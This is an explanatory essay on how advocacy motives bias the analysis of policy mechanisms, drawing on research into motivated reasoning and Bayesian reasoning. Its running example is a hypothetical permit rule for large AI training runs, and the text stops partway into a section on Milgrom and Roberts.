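# How advocacy motives affect the technical analysis of policy mechanisms

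## Analysing a policy mechanism, and arguing for one

A policy mechanism is the chain of causes by which a rule or plan should bring about an outcome. A cigarette tax, for example, lowers lung cancer rates only if shops raise their prices, smokers then buy fewer cigarettes, and smuggled ones do not make up the difference. Each step is a link that must hold, given that the earlier ones held, for the plan to work. Many people who study these links also want the policy to pass or to fail. An advocacy motive is a wish of this kind for an analysis to favour one position, and it can come from a person's convictions, role or interests. The idea that such wishes affect how people interpret evidence goes back at least to Francis Bacon, as MacCoun (1998) notes in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, and psychologists have tested it by experiment since the 1970s.

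### The links of a permit rule

Suppose a government proposes that nobody may train an AI model above a stated amount of computation without a permit. Computation means the total number of arithmetic operations that the developer's chips perform during training. The rule's supporters hope that it will lower the risk from dangerous systems. For that to happen, five links must hold:

1. The legislature enacts the rule as proposed, without (say) an exemption that covers most large developers.
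2. The regulator can detect large training runs, including those whose operators never applied for a permit.
3. Developers comply, and do not move abroad, split one run into several smaller ones or simply pay the fine.
4. Computation tracks the dangerous capabilities, so that the models above the line are the ones to worry about.
5. Somebody uses any delay to reduce risk, for instance by testing a model for longer and repairing what the tests turn up.

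Each link assumes that the earlier ones hold. The compliance question is about how developers behave once the rule is enacted and a regulator can see their training runs; how they behave under a voluntary code is a separate question. Because every link must hold, one weak link lowers the odds of the whole chain, however strong the others are.

Whether the mechanism works is also separate from whether the policy is worth having. Someone may think all five links hold and still oppose the rule because they believe permits would slow useful research. Someone else may doubt that regulators can detect hidden runs but support the rule as a step towards better monitoring.

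Two analysts might examine the same five links for different purposes. The first is doing open mapping, which means she has to find out what would happen with and without the rule and has no conclusion to defend. On detection, she would list the ways to hide a training run alongside the ways to find one, put a rough probability on the result, and note what evidence would change it. The second has to persuade a parliamentary committee. His memo will dwell on electricity use and records of chip sales if he works for the rule's supporters, or on smuggled chips and runs spread over many sites if he works for its opponents. Every sentence in either memo may be true. The opponents' writer does have an easier job in one respect, because he can defeat the mechanism by showing that one link fails, while the supporters' writer must defend all five.

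### Accuracy goals and directional goals

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, by the psychologist Kunda (1990), draws the corresponding distinction between states of mind. A person with an accuracy goal wants to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants to reach a particular one. In Kunda's account, people with an accuracy goal use the beliefs and rules of inference they consider most appropriate, and people with a directional goal use those they consider most likely to yield the conclusion they want. For example, someone who hopes to do well at university may recall more past successes than failures, yet feel objective because he does not notice that he has searched only part of his memory.

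Kunda suggests that wanting a particular conclusion may affect only which question people ask. People who test a hypothesis tend to look for cases that fit it, whether or not they care about the answer. A supporter of the permit rule who asks whether a regulator could find a large training run will therefore think of ways to find one, while an opponent who asks whether a developer could hide one will think of ways to hide it.

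Kunda argues that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. In one experiment she reviews, researchers led people to endorse a law restricting free speech. Afterwards these people opposed the law less than a control group did, but they still opposed it. In another, heavy caffeine drinkers read an article that linked caffeine to disease. They rated its methods as less sound than unthreatened readers did, but they could still tell the stronger parts of the method from the weaker ones. Kunda concedes that most of the evidence for a biased memory search is indirect, but several separate lines of research find this limit on what people can justify to themselves.

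An analyst's wishes therefore affect the analysis more when the evidence is unclear. MacCoun cites research on juries in which personal sentiment affected verdicts mainly when the trial evidence was ambiguous. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, used a national survey that was under way when a video was unexpectedly released during the Partygate scandal, which concerned gatherings in British government offices under Covid restrictions. Even the governing party's supporters lowered their ratings of the government after the release. The evidence about a proposed permit rule is less clear than a video. Most of the links in its mechanism are forecasts about a system that does not exist yet, and a competent writer can make a respectable case on either side of several of them.

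Wanting to be accurate helps, but not always. Kunda lists several studies in which a bias persisted despite incentives or appeals to be accurate, apparently because people had no better method. People can also want to be accurate and favour a particular conclusion at the same time. Participants who expected to date one of three people on a tape paid that person more attention and remembered more about them, but also liked them better. A thorough analysis of a mechanism therefore does not prove that the analyst had no preference.

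### MacCoun's classification

MacCoun, a psychologist who taught public policy at Berkeley, sorted biases in the use of research into five prototypes. They differ in whether the person intends the bias (is aware of it and could do otherwise), whether it comes from a preference, and whether any accepted set of norms would justify it. The table's examples apply his scheme to the detection link.

| Prototype | What the analyst does | Intended? | Moved by a preference? | Example |
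|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Fabricates, conceals or distorts evidence | Yes | Yes | Deletes the failed trials of a monitoring method |
| Advocacy | Selects and stresses evidence for one side, without concealment or fabrication | Yes | Yes | Leads with the successful trials and puts the rest in an annex |
| Cold bias | Errs while honestly trying to be accurate | No | No | Studies only the training runs that regulators found |
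| Hot bias | Wants one outcome and, without intending to, reads the evidence accordingly | No | Yes | Looks for flaws only in the unwelcome trials |
| Sceptical processing | Reads the evidence fairly, but starts from a different prior or demands more proof | No | No | Accepts every trial, but wants near certainty before relying on the method |

Motivated reasoning, in which the wish for a conclusion affects how people seek, weigh or report evidence, includes hot bias and much of advocacy. MacCoun does not condemn everything in the table. He considers advocacy defensible inside an openly partisan organisation or an adversarial procedure such as a trial, where everyone knows what the speaker is doing. He says sceptical processing is arguably not a fault, though the grounds for this view are controversial. He also grants that researchers often cannot tell hot from cold bias in a given case.

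### Telling motivated reasoning from its neighbours

If two analysts disagree about detection, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. People are quick to assume that the other side is biased. MacCoun describes research in which partisans on both sides saw the same news coverage as hostile to them and attributed their opponents' views to ideology. Five other explanations need to be ruled out before a disagreement is attributed to motivated reasoning.

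Lying differs from motivated reasoning in that the liar does not believe the claim. The test is what people say or do when they have no need to persuade anyone. Scientists funded by tobacco companies are the standard example of sold objectivity, yet MacCoun reports being surprised by surveys in which a majority of them acknowledged that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. Any who held that belief but denied it in public were lying, because motivated reasoning would have changed the belief itself, though the survey result as MacCoun gives it does not show how many did deny it. The equivalent for the permit rule is a lobbyist who tells a committee that regulators could never find a hidden training run, and then warns his clients that they would be caught.

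**Expectation bias** occurs when someone checks a result less carefully because she expected it, whether or not she wanted it. Physics has examples with no policy at stake. Nichols and Hull, who made the first quantitative measurement of the pressure of light, reported agreement with Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* reports that later physicists found several mistakes in their calculations, including logarithms to the wrong base, and that the corrected results differed from the theory by 10%. Jeng thinks it reasonable to suppose that Nichols and Hull would have rechecked their arithmetic if their errors had moved the results away from the theory. That is a conjecture about two people, but *Not Normal* (2016), a study of the uncertainties in scientific measurements, makes the general point that researchers go to great lengths to rule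 out a mistake before they publish a result far from earlier ones.

Separating the effects of expectation and desire requires a finding that is expected but unwelcome. Suppose a supporter of the permit rule expects developers to evade it, and reads a flawed study reporting that they do. If she overlooks the flaws, her expectation is affecting her judgement. If she criticises the study's methods but would have accepted a similarly flawed study with results she liked, her desire is affecting it. The two may be harder to separate than this suggests. Kunda thought that expectations and wishes might work through the same process, and found that people criticised implausible good news about caffeine as much as threatening news.

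**Differing priors.** A prior is the probability that someone gives a claim before seeing the evidence in question. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Let two analysts read the same report on detection and agree on a likelihood ratio of 3. One began at 20% and moves to about 43%; the other began at 80% and moves to about 92%. They still disagree, and neither has made a mistake. What marks motivated reasoning, for Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, is that people change the weight they give the same piece of evidence according to whether it suits their group. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, writes this as an extra term in Bayes' rule:

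log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + φ × motive

The motive term represents how much more attractive one answer is than the other, and φ represents how susceptible the person is to that difference. When φ is zero, the formula is ordinary Bayesian updating.

Thaler's test rules out the other two terms as explanations. He asked roughly 1,000 Americans factual questions on subjects such as crime, climate and gun laws. For each question, they gave the figure they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A message then told them that the true answer was above, or below, their figure. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and they had to judge which. Because they already considered the two directions equally likely, the message gave them no information about its source, whatever their prior. Yet they thought messages that favoured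 their own party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source. The effect appeared on eight of the nine political topics, and Thaler replicated the main findings a year later. The effect was moderate, and the participants were recruited online and judged artificial messages.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, designed a test with realistic information, based on the fact that the order of evidence doesn't affect a Bayesian's final belief. In their first study, 1,500 Americans read about real ballot proposals, with politicians' endorsements shown either before or after a reason for or against. The order had no detectable effect, which is hard to reconcile with Thaler's result. In their second study, they randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. When participants learned their side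 only after reading the material, a proposal's defenders rated their own likelihood of voting for it about 7% higher than its critics did. When participants knew their side beforehand, the difference was nearly 12%. Little and Nunnari acknowledge that order can affect memory for other reasons. Still, the contrast between the studies suggests that having to persuade others can itself give people a directional goal.

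**Differing values.** Two people can agree on a probability and part ways over what to do with it. MacCoun gives a simple formula for the standard of proof, the probability above which a person should accept a claim:

p* = u(FP) / [u(FN) + u(FP)]

where u(FP) is the person's aversion to accepting a false claim and u(FN) the aversion to rejecting a true one. Say that both analysts put the chance that the permit rule would work at 60%. One considers a useless rule three times as bad as a missed chance to reduce risk, so her threshold is 3/4 and she rejects the claim that it would work. The other weighs the errors the opposite way, has a threshold of 1/4, and accepts it. The test is to ask both for the number before asking for the verdict. Different values can justify different verdicts, MacCoun points out, but they cannot justify different readings of how strong the evidence is.

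**Selection into a field.** Suppose nine in ten researchers who study AI permits favour them. The evidence may have convinced them, they may have talked themselves into it, or people who already favoured permits may have been the ones who took up the subject. MacCoun remarks that activist motives drew many social scientists to their disciplines. Surveying researchers as they enter the field would help distinguish these three explanations. If nine in ten newcomers already favoured permits, the field's research did not produce the agreement, and it could have arisen without anyone reasoning badly. MacCoun adds that what researchers find also influences what they favour.

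### Commitment, neutrality and being right

A committed analyst may still be right. Nichols and Hull were careless in checking a result that favoured Maxwell's theory, but the corrected figures still supported it. MacCoun describes an experiment in which experts on both sides of the debate over extrasensory perception rated studies more favourably when the results suited them. The effect was stronger among the sceptics than among the parapsychologists, but that gives little reason to believe in telepathy. A person may also be committed to a policy because she studied its mechanism first and found that the links held. Evidence of a motive is a reason to check her work on each link, but only the check can show whether the work is sound.

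An analyst who states no position may still have an advocacy motive. MacCoun cites a textbook of policy analysis that describes three professional roles: the objective technician, the issue advocate, and the client's advocate, who uses ambiguity in the data to balance loyalty to the facts against loyalty to whoever commissioned the work. A consultant to a ministry that has already announced the permit rule may hold no view on AI and still have a strong reason to find that regulators can detect training runs. An academic who predicted this in print years ago may also have a strong reason to find it, since MacCoun suspects that purely motivational bias is strongest when researchers resist reconsidering positions they have publicly endorsed. In his account, advocacy becomes a problem when the audience has not agreed to an adversarial contest. Readers of the consultant's report may not know to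 look for the arguments it leaves out, as they would with a campaign group's memo.

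## How commitment to a position distorts each step of an analysis

Suppose two analysts are each writing a report on whether the permit rule would lower the risk from dangerous AI systems. One hopes the legislature will pass the rule, and the other hopes it will not. Neither would invent or conceal a figure. Their reports may still differ widely, because an analysis involves many small choices, most of which have more than one defensible answer, and an analyst's hopes can affect all of them.

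### The question and the options

Both analysts begin by deciding what to look for. As Kunda observed, people tend to look for cases that fit the hypothesis they start with. In MacCoun's example, someone testing whether environmental regulations reduce employment lists places with strict rules and high unemployment. A sound test would give equal weight to places with strict rules and low unemployment, or lax rules and high unemployment. The habit is sometimes an efficient way to reach the right answer, but it makes the choice of hypothesis important. The supporter of the permit rule asks whether permits have made other industries safer and lists the industries where accidents fell, while the opponent asks whether permits have driven firms abroad and lists the firms that left.

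They also have to decide what to compare the rule with. The supporter compares it with doing nothing, while the opponent compares it with a law that makes developers pay for any harm their models cause, which she thinks would be cheaper. Both comparisons are useful, but almost any plan is better than a bad enough alternative. A plan can be better than nothing and still be worse than the best alternative.

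Each analyst must then describe the options, and may be tempted to describe the favoured one as its designers intended and the other as people would actually run it. In the supporter's report, the permit office has enough staff and decides every case within a month, while the alternative, voluntary promises by developers, is presented with a list of those already broken. In the opponent's report, the permit office is short of staff and a year behind, while the courts apply her liability law quickly and correctly. Each may be right about the option they dislike. Suppose, with invented figures, that either the permit rule or the liability law would cut the risk by 40% if everything went to plan, and by 15% after the usual delays, mistakes and evasion. An analyst who treats the two alike will find them equally effective. If the supporter compares an ideal permit office with real courts, and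 the opponent compares ideal courts with a real permit office, each will find their own policy ahead by 25 percentage points.

### Welcome and unwelcome evidence

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich suggested that people hold evidence to different standards depending on what they want to believe. When they want a claim to be true, they ask, in effect, "Can I believe this?", and when they want it to be false, they ask "Must I believe this?" Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) explain in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* that the first question is easy to answer with a yes because nearly every claim has some evidence in its favour, and the second is easy to answer with a no because nearly every study has some flaw in its method, analysis or choice of subjects.

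Their own experiment used a logic puzzle that only about a fifth of people usually solve. Forty-four students filled in a questionnaire that classed them as high or low in "emotional lability", meaning how strong and changeable their emotions were. They then heard that scientists were studying a sample of monks and rabbis to test whether everyone in one of the classes had died early. Each of four cards represented one man, with his class on one side and whether he died early or late on the other. The visible sides read "low", "high", "early death" and "late death", and the students had to choose the two cards that would test the claim.

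If the claim is that every man in the low class died early, the right cards are "low" and "late death", because only a man in the low class who died late could refute it. Most people overlook the "late death" card. Only 2 of the 20 students with no reason to feel threatened by the claim chose correctly, compared with 11 of the 24 whose own class supposedly died early. In a second experiment, where the claim was a stereotype, participants threatened by it also did much better.

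The first experiment was small, and a puzzle about one's own death is quite different from policy analysis. Still, the students who wanted to reject the claim reasoned better about it than the others did. This suggests that the opponent's criticisms of pro-permit studies may well be sound, and that the main weakness of her report will be that she looks less hard for flaws in the studies she likes.

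Experts show a similar pattern. MacCoun describes a 1977 experiment in which Mahoney sent specialists in behaviour modification one of five versions of a manuscript whose findings could conflict with their own approach. All five described the same method and differed only in their results and discussion. The specialists rated the method more highly, and were more willing to see the paper published, when the results supported their views. The manuscript also contained an accidental typing error that mattered technically, and specialists who received unwelcome results were significantly more likely to notice it.

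Lord, Ross and Lepper ran a similar test in 1979 with 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. All of them read two fictitious studies, one finding that the penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. One study compared different states, and the other compared the same states before and after they adopted the penalty. For half the students, the researchers swapped which method produced which finding. Students preferred the study that agreed with them, whichever method it used. One supporter of the death penalty praised the careful selection of states when the comparison across states showed deterrence, while another complained of "too many flaws in the picking of the states" when it showed none. MacCoun judges that later research provides strong evidence of this bias in rating studies, although the effect is hard to reproduce among people with moderate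 views. He finds only weak support for the better-known claim that mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart.

Research summarised in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) found that people read arguments against their beliefs more slowly and think of more objections to them. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021) points out that some of this extra scrutiny is reasonable when the belief rests on many reliable sources. But an analyst who checks surprising results more closely for that reason should also do so when she likes the results.

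### When the search stops

In a 1992 study that MacCoun reviews, Ditto and Lopez gave students a medical test for a fictitious enzyme that the students believed could be dangerous. Those who tested positive were more than twice as likely as the others to test themselves again, which can be a sensible response to bad news. But they also rated the disease as less serious and more common than the others did, which looks more like self-protection than caution.

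An analyst can treat a statistical result the same way. He looks for errors when the result is unwelcome and corrects the real ones he finds, but he writes up a welcome result without checking it as hard. Each correction may improve the analysis, yet the errors that help his side remain.

The effect can be large even if he makes no errors at all. Suppose the supporter wants to estimate how much earlier permit rules reduced accidents in other industries. He has to choose which countries and years to include, which accidents to count and which statistical model to use. One full set of such choices is a specification. If each defensible specification has a probability p of giving a welcome result, and r of them are independent, the probability of at least one welcome result is

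1 − (1 − p)^r

With p at 20%, three tries give a 49% chance, five give 67% and ten give 89%. Specifications that share the same data are not fully independent, so ten of them would usually give a chance lower than 89%, but a computer can run hundreds. The supporter may stop at the sixth specification because he sincerely believes it is the best, and a reader who sees only that one will find nothing wrong with it. The problem can also arise with neutral analysts. If ten of them each try one specification and a campaign group publishes the result it likes best, the chance is the same as when one supporter tries all ten.

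MacCoun uses this formula for a different purpose, to calculate the chance that at least one member of a group solves a problem. He adds that in real groups, one person with the right answer rarely persuades the rest without some support. An analyst working alone has nobody to persuade, so he can stop after a single welcome result.

### How people respond to the rule

Suppose that 20 training runs last year exceeded the proposed limit. The supporter may conclude that the permit office would have examined all 20. But the developers planned those runs when there was no limit, and under one, some of them would train slightly smaller models or split a run in two. If eight did so, the office would examine only 12. The opponent may make the corresponding mistake about the regulator, listing all the ways developers could adapt but assuming that the permit office would keep applying the original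 rule.

Each response provokes another. Developers split their runs, so the regulator starts to count linked runs as one. Developers then move abroad, and governments respond by agreeing on a common limit. An analyst with limited time has to stop somewhere, and there is no obvious place to do so. The supporter will find it natural to stop after a move by the regulator or the governments, and the opponent after a move by the developers. To avoid this, both would have to estimate how likely each response is and how long it would take, which is much harder than listing the responses.

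### The summary

After three months, the supporter might estimate in the body of the report that the rule has a 10% to 40% chance of working, depending mostly on whether regulators can detect hidden runs, about which there is little evidence. The opponent might give much the same range. But in the summaries, which are all most legislators will read, the supporter might write that permits are a practical way to reduce the risk, while the opponent writes that they would not work.

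Doubts about a study can disappear from a summary even when the analyst has no motive to omit them. MacCoun describes a memory error in which people remember information but forget its source, and he considers this serious when they also forget warnings about a study's method. An analyst who wants a particular conclusion has less reason to recheck the supporting studies for such warnings. Wilson and colleagues found in 1993 that professional scientists rated identical methods more favourably when the topic was important. Supporters and opponents of AI permits may be lenient for the same reason, since both tend to think that a great deal depends on the outcome.

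MacCoun cites research that found only weak support for the idea that wanting something to be true makes people think it more likely, and he concludes that biases in interpreting research are often subtle and small. But small biases can add up to a large one in the analysis of a policy mechanism.

### How small tilts compound

To estimate the chance that the permit rule would work, an analyst multiplies the probabilities of its five links. The figures here are invented. If each link has a probability of 0.7, the plan works with a probability of 0.7⁵, or 0.17. Suppose the supporter puts each link a little higher, at 0.8, and the opponent puts each a little lower, at 0.6. The supporter's result is 0.33 and the opponent's is 0.08. They disagree by a factor of four about the plan, although on any single link they would seem fairly close. The gap grows with the number of links:

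| Number of links | Each at 0.6 | Each at 0.7 | Each at 0.8 | Ratio of highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 18 |

Ordinary mistakes do less damage because they partly cancel. An analyst who estimates two links 0.1 too high, two 0.1 too low and one correctly gets 0.16, close to the correct 0.17. An advocacy motive biases every estimate in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel.

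Each probability must also be conditional on the earlier links. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the regulator can detect large runs. Developers have an 80% chance of complying if it can and a 10% chance if it cannot, so their overall chance of complying is 52% (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1). An analyst who multiplies 0.6 by 0.52 gets 0.31 for the two links together, but the correct answer is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. Here the mistake favours the opponent. It can also favour the supporter, for example on the last link. Developers who chose to slow down might use the extra time for safety tests, while those forced to by law might spend it on lobbying. The relevant figure would then be the one for developers under compulsion, and the figure for developers in general would be too high.

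### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, named the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a critic makes almost anything look improbable by listing many steps that must all happen, giving each a modest probability and multiplying. The standard example, from the entry *Multiple stage fallacy* in the online reference work Arbital, is an August 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to just under 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of his passing the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on the result, put it at 75%.

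Arbital grants that a low estimate may have been reasonable in 2015, since Trump's success surprised many people. The likelier error was in the later stages. A candidate who has won four stages against expectations is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance in the fifth should go up. Silver certainly knew that the probabilities had to be conditional, but it is hard to change one's mind as much for an imagined surprise as for a real one. He also treated every stage as necessary, but Trump won enough delegates in the fifth to avoid the contested convention that Silver had expected in the sixth.

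An opponent of the permit rule can use this method without realising it. The opponent might split each of the five links, originally given a probability of 0.7, into two steps. Detection, for example, becomes finding the data centre and then proving what its chips were doing. Each of the ten steps now needs a probability of about 0.84 to keep the total at 0.17. But people tend to avoid high probabilities, and 0.7 still sounds generous. At 0.7 per step, the total falls to 0.03, a sixth of what it was, although the opponent has learned nothing new about the rule.

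Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should estimate probabilities in this way. His warning about the numbers is fair, but his conclusion is too strong. The probability that all the links hold equals the product of their conditional probabilities, however badly people estimate them, and one famous failure does not show that such estimates are usually too low. Considering the links separately also makes it easier to see which of them is weak. The links do need to be able to fail separately, and the total should include any other way the rule could reduce risk.

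Supporters can make the reverse error by listing many routes to success. Suppose a supporter names five ways permits might reduce risk, such as forcing developers to run tests or deterring the most reckless developers, and gives each a 30% chance of working. If the five were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. But if all five depend on the regulator's ability to detect training runs, they will tend to fail together. In the extreme case, where they all succeed or all fail, the chance that at least one works is only 30%.

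### One-sided policy debates

Yudkowsky's March 2007 essay "Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided" began with a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson for shops that could sell products the government would otherwise ban. Yudkowsky remarked that the shops would probably cause the death of at least one innocent person who made a foolish choice. To his surprise, people took this to mean that he opposed the idea. He thought he had merely stated a likely consequence, which a supporter of the shops could accept.

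The essay distinguishes questions of fact from choices with many consequences. In a later post on the same website, Schubert traces this difference to what produces the evidence. If natural selection produced the living things on Earth, it also produced the many observations that biologists use as evidence for it, so nearly all the good evidence should point the same way. But even if lower taxes are the right policy, that fact does not produce the arguments about them. A tax cut has separate effects on public services, investment and inequality, and there is no reason to expect all of them to be good. Schubert thinks the best explanation for someone believing that every valid argument favours lower taxes is a bias such as the affect heuristic, the habit of judging something's risks and benefits by how much one likes it.

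Whether regulators can detect a large training run is a question of fact, so a report on the permit rule may reasonably find that nearly all the evidence on detection points one way. It would be more surprising if it also found that the rule would cost developers almost nothing, leave useful research untouched and strengthen the country's industry. An opponent can be just as one-sided, and may claim both that developers would easily evade the rule and that it would cripple them. A rule could bind some developers and not others, but the same developer can't both evade the rule and be crippled by obeying it.

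Some policies are better on every count. Suppose the permit office requires each application both on paper and online, and someone proposes dropping the paper version. Applicants would save time, the office would save storage space, and the two versions could no longer contradict each other. Paper would survive a computer failure, but a second electronic copy would be a better backup. An analyst would be wrong to apply the essay's title as a strict rule here and either suspect the proposal's supporters of bias or exaggerate the value of a paper backup to make her report look balanced.

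Yudkowsky's argument gives a reason not to expect all of a policy's consequences to be good, but it does not show that they can't be. The summary of the essay in *[SEQ RERUN] Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided* is more cautious, saying that policy questions should "only rarely" appear one-sided to an objective observer. Suppose a typical small reform has four independent consequences, each as likely to be good as bad. All four will be good in one case out of 16, so a government that considers hundreds of reforms will find many with no drawbacks.

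When a policy is better on every count, officials can usually adopt it without a debate, so the policies people do argue about are more likely to involve a real trade-off. But an argument may also continue only because someone benefits from the current arrangement, such as the firm that prints the paper forms. Whether a policy is better on every count also depends on the alternatives. Dropping the paper version of an application is better than keeping it, but it might not be better than redesigning the whole application. An analyst who wants to show that a policy has no drawbacks can often do so by leaving out the best alternative.

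## What an advocate's analysis is worth as evidence

A legislator voting on the permit rule will receive reports from people who want it to pass or fail. She cannot repeat all their work, and she would have little left to read if she ignored everyone with a motive, so she has to decide how much each report should change her mind.

### The argument of "The Bottom Line"

Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line*, published in September 2007, describes an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Signs suggest which box it is, but none is known to be perfectly reliable. Boxes with diamonds, for example, are more likely to carry a blue stamp. A "clever arguer" offers to argue for whichever owner pays him more, and the owner of box B wins the bidding. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond. Then he fills the space above with signs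 that favour box B and leaves out those that favour box A.

In Yudkowsky's example, the sentence the arguer writes at the bottom of the page is evidence only of who paid more, because he would have written it wherever the diamond was. Nothing he adds above it can change that. A curious inquirer instead lists the signs on both boxes first, and then writes that box B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond. Her number is evidence about the diamond because she would have written a different one if the signs had been different.

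The arguer's conclusion could carry some information if the bidding did. Yudkowsky notes that owners may be readier to hire an advocate when they think they have a good case, or may bid more when they fear they have a bad one. A contributor to the online discussion *Against the Bottom Line* makes the related point that every conclusion comes from some process, and what matters is how good that process was. One supporter of the permit rule may have chosen her side after reading a careful history of permits in other industries, and another because his friends support it. Only her choice is evidence that the rule would work, even if they write identical reports.

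Few analysts are as fixed in their views as the clever arguer in Yudkowsky's essay. One reader of the essay imagined an author who starts with a tentative answer of 65, when an unbiased analysis would give 45, and moves to 55 as he works through the arguments. His answer is still biased, but it depends partly on the evidence.

Yudkowsky wrote the essay mainly to warn readers about their own thinking. He describes a car owner whose brakes squeal and who looks for reasons not to repair them. If the owner is really following the rule "never repair anything expensive", his safety depends on how good that rule is, not on the reasons he finds afterwards.

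### Arguments that readers can check

The arguments for a conclusion may have value as evidence even when the conclusion itself has none. If the arguer points to a blue stamp and the bidders can see it, the stamp is as good a sign as if a neutral person had pointed to it. Yudkowsky accepts this, remarking that when the cleverest arguer in the world says the Sun is shining, it is still probably daytime.

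Mathematical proof is the clearest case where an author's motive does not matter, because anyone with the training can check each step and no omitted fact can undo a valid proof. Some parts of a policy analysis are like this, such as the arithmetic that combines the links in its argument. But most of the analysis rests on a selection of evidence, and what was left out may matter as much as what was included.

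Suppose researchers have run ten trials of a method for detecting hidden training runs, and each trial has a 60% chance of success if the method is reliable and a 40% chance if it is not. A supporter sends a legislator a memo describing three successful trials, and she confirms that all three took place as described. If she initially thought it 50% likely that the method was reliable, and she treats the three trials as all the evidence, she will now think it 77% likely. But if she knows that there were ten trials and that the supporter would have mentioned every success, she can infer that the other seven failed, and her probability should fall to 16%. Every statement in the memo is true, so checking them would not have protected her unless she also knew how many trials there were.

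### How far a report should change a reader's mind

The legislator often sees little more than a report's conclusion. She can still learn from it if she knows roughly how often its author would have reached the same conclusion about a plan that would fail. Suppose she thinks the permit rule has a 50% chance of working, and that a neutral analyst and a supporter behave as in this table. All the figures are invented.

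| Report | Chance of this report if the rule would work | Chance of this report if it would not | Reader's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral analyst, favourable | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Neutral analyst, unfavourable | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Supporter, favourable | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Supporter, unfavourable | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

Because she began at 50%, the last column is the first figure divided by the sum of the first two. For the supporter's favourable report this is

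0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) = 0.58

The supporter usually reports favourably whether or not the rule would work, so a favourable report raises the legislator's probability only a little. An unfavourable report is stronger evidence than the same report from a neutral analyst, because the supporter rarely writes one unless the case against the rule is hard to avoid. On these figures, the supporter would write an unfavourable report only 17.5% of the time. A legislator who did what the supporter recommended would be right 62.5% of the time, compared with 80% if she followed the neutral analyst. Yudkowsky's clever arguer is the limiting case, who always reports favourably and so leaves the reader at 50%.

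Suppose the legislator also hears from an opponent who is equally biased in the other direction, and that the two reports are independent of each other given whether the rule would work. About two-thirds of the time, the supporter will say that the rule would work and the opponent will say that it would not. Their conclusions then cancel exactly and her probability returns to 50%, so she can learn something only from the evidence in the reports. If both say the rule would work, which happens 16% of the time, her probability should rise to 89%.

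The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.70, which a real legislator would have to guess. If a supporter would endorse 90% of the plans that fail, a favourable report raises her probability that the plan will work to only 51%. If he would endorse 40% of them, the report raises it to 70%. Her own wishes may affect her guess, so it helps to look up how often the same organisation has reported against its own side. She must also know which side that is. A developer that publicly supports permits but privately hopes they will fail loses nothing by reporting that they would not work.

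### When an author's motive is relevant

*Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) argues that people filter what others tell them in at least two ways. They judge whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and they check whether the claim fits what they already believe. A speaker who cannot count on being trusted can instead offer an argument that starts from premises the listener already accepts.

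An author's motive is a reason to trust the author less, so it matters wherever the reader has to rely on trust. A legislator has to trust the author when a report uses confidential interviews, a computer model that outsiders cannot run, or a judgement based on "long experience", and when she cannot tell which studies the author left out. In these cases, knowing that a chip maker paid for the report should change how much weight she gives it.

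Citing an advocate's motive is a fallacy, called circumstantial ad hominem, when it replaces an answer to an argument that the reader can check. Suppose an opponent of a policy calculates that the permit office would need 200 inspectors, and publishes the workload figures and the arithmetic. A supporter who replies only that the opponent works for a developer has not found an error in the calculation. The opponent's job is a good reason to ask whether the opponent chose an unusually busy year, but the answer has to come from the figures.

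Many cases lie in between. Mercier and Sperber note that fallacies of argument, unlike errors in formal logic, come in degrees. A slippery slope warning, for example, is stronger when the first step is more likely to lead to the rest. Likewise, an objection to someone's motive is stronger when more of their work is hidden.

An analyst's motive cannot show that a conclusion is false, because a committed analyst may still be right. Even the supporter's favourable report in the table raised the legislator's probability a little. She should also avoid counting the same bias twice. If she found the seven trials missing from the supporter's memo, she would have no reason to discount the memo again for its author's motive.

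Yudkowsky warns against turning his argument into a "Fully General Counterargument", an objection someone could use against any conclusion they dislike. Nearly everyone in a policy debate has some motive, so a reader who looks for motives only in unwelcome reports can dismiss all of them. In a comment under the essay, he adds that a reader of someone else's article still needs to know whether its author selected the evidence. Other readers suggested ways to find out, such as looking at the author's past accuracy, checking that the author has no incentive for bias, and spot-checking for missing evidence. The reader who proposed spot checks warned that they fail if the checker's own source has the same bias. The legislator can at least ask both sides the same questions.

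### What a sceptical reader can learn from interested parties

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts study when a decision-maker can get all the information she needs from people with a stake in the outcome. They assume she can verify what these people tell her, so they can withhold facts but cannot falsify them.

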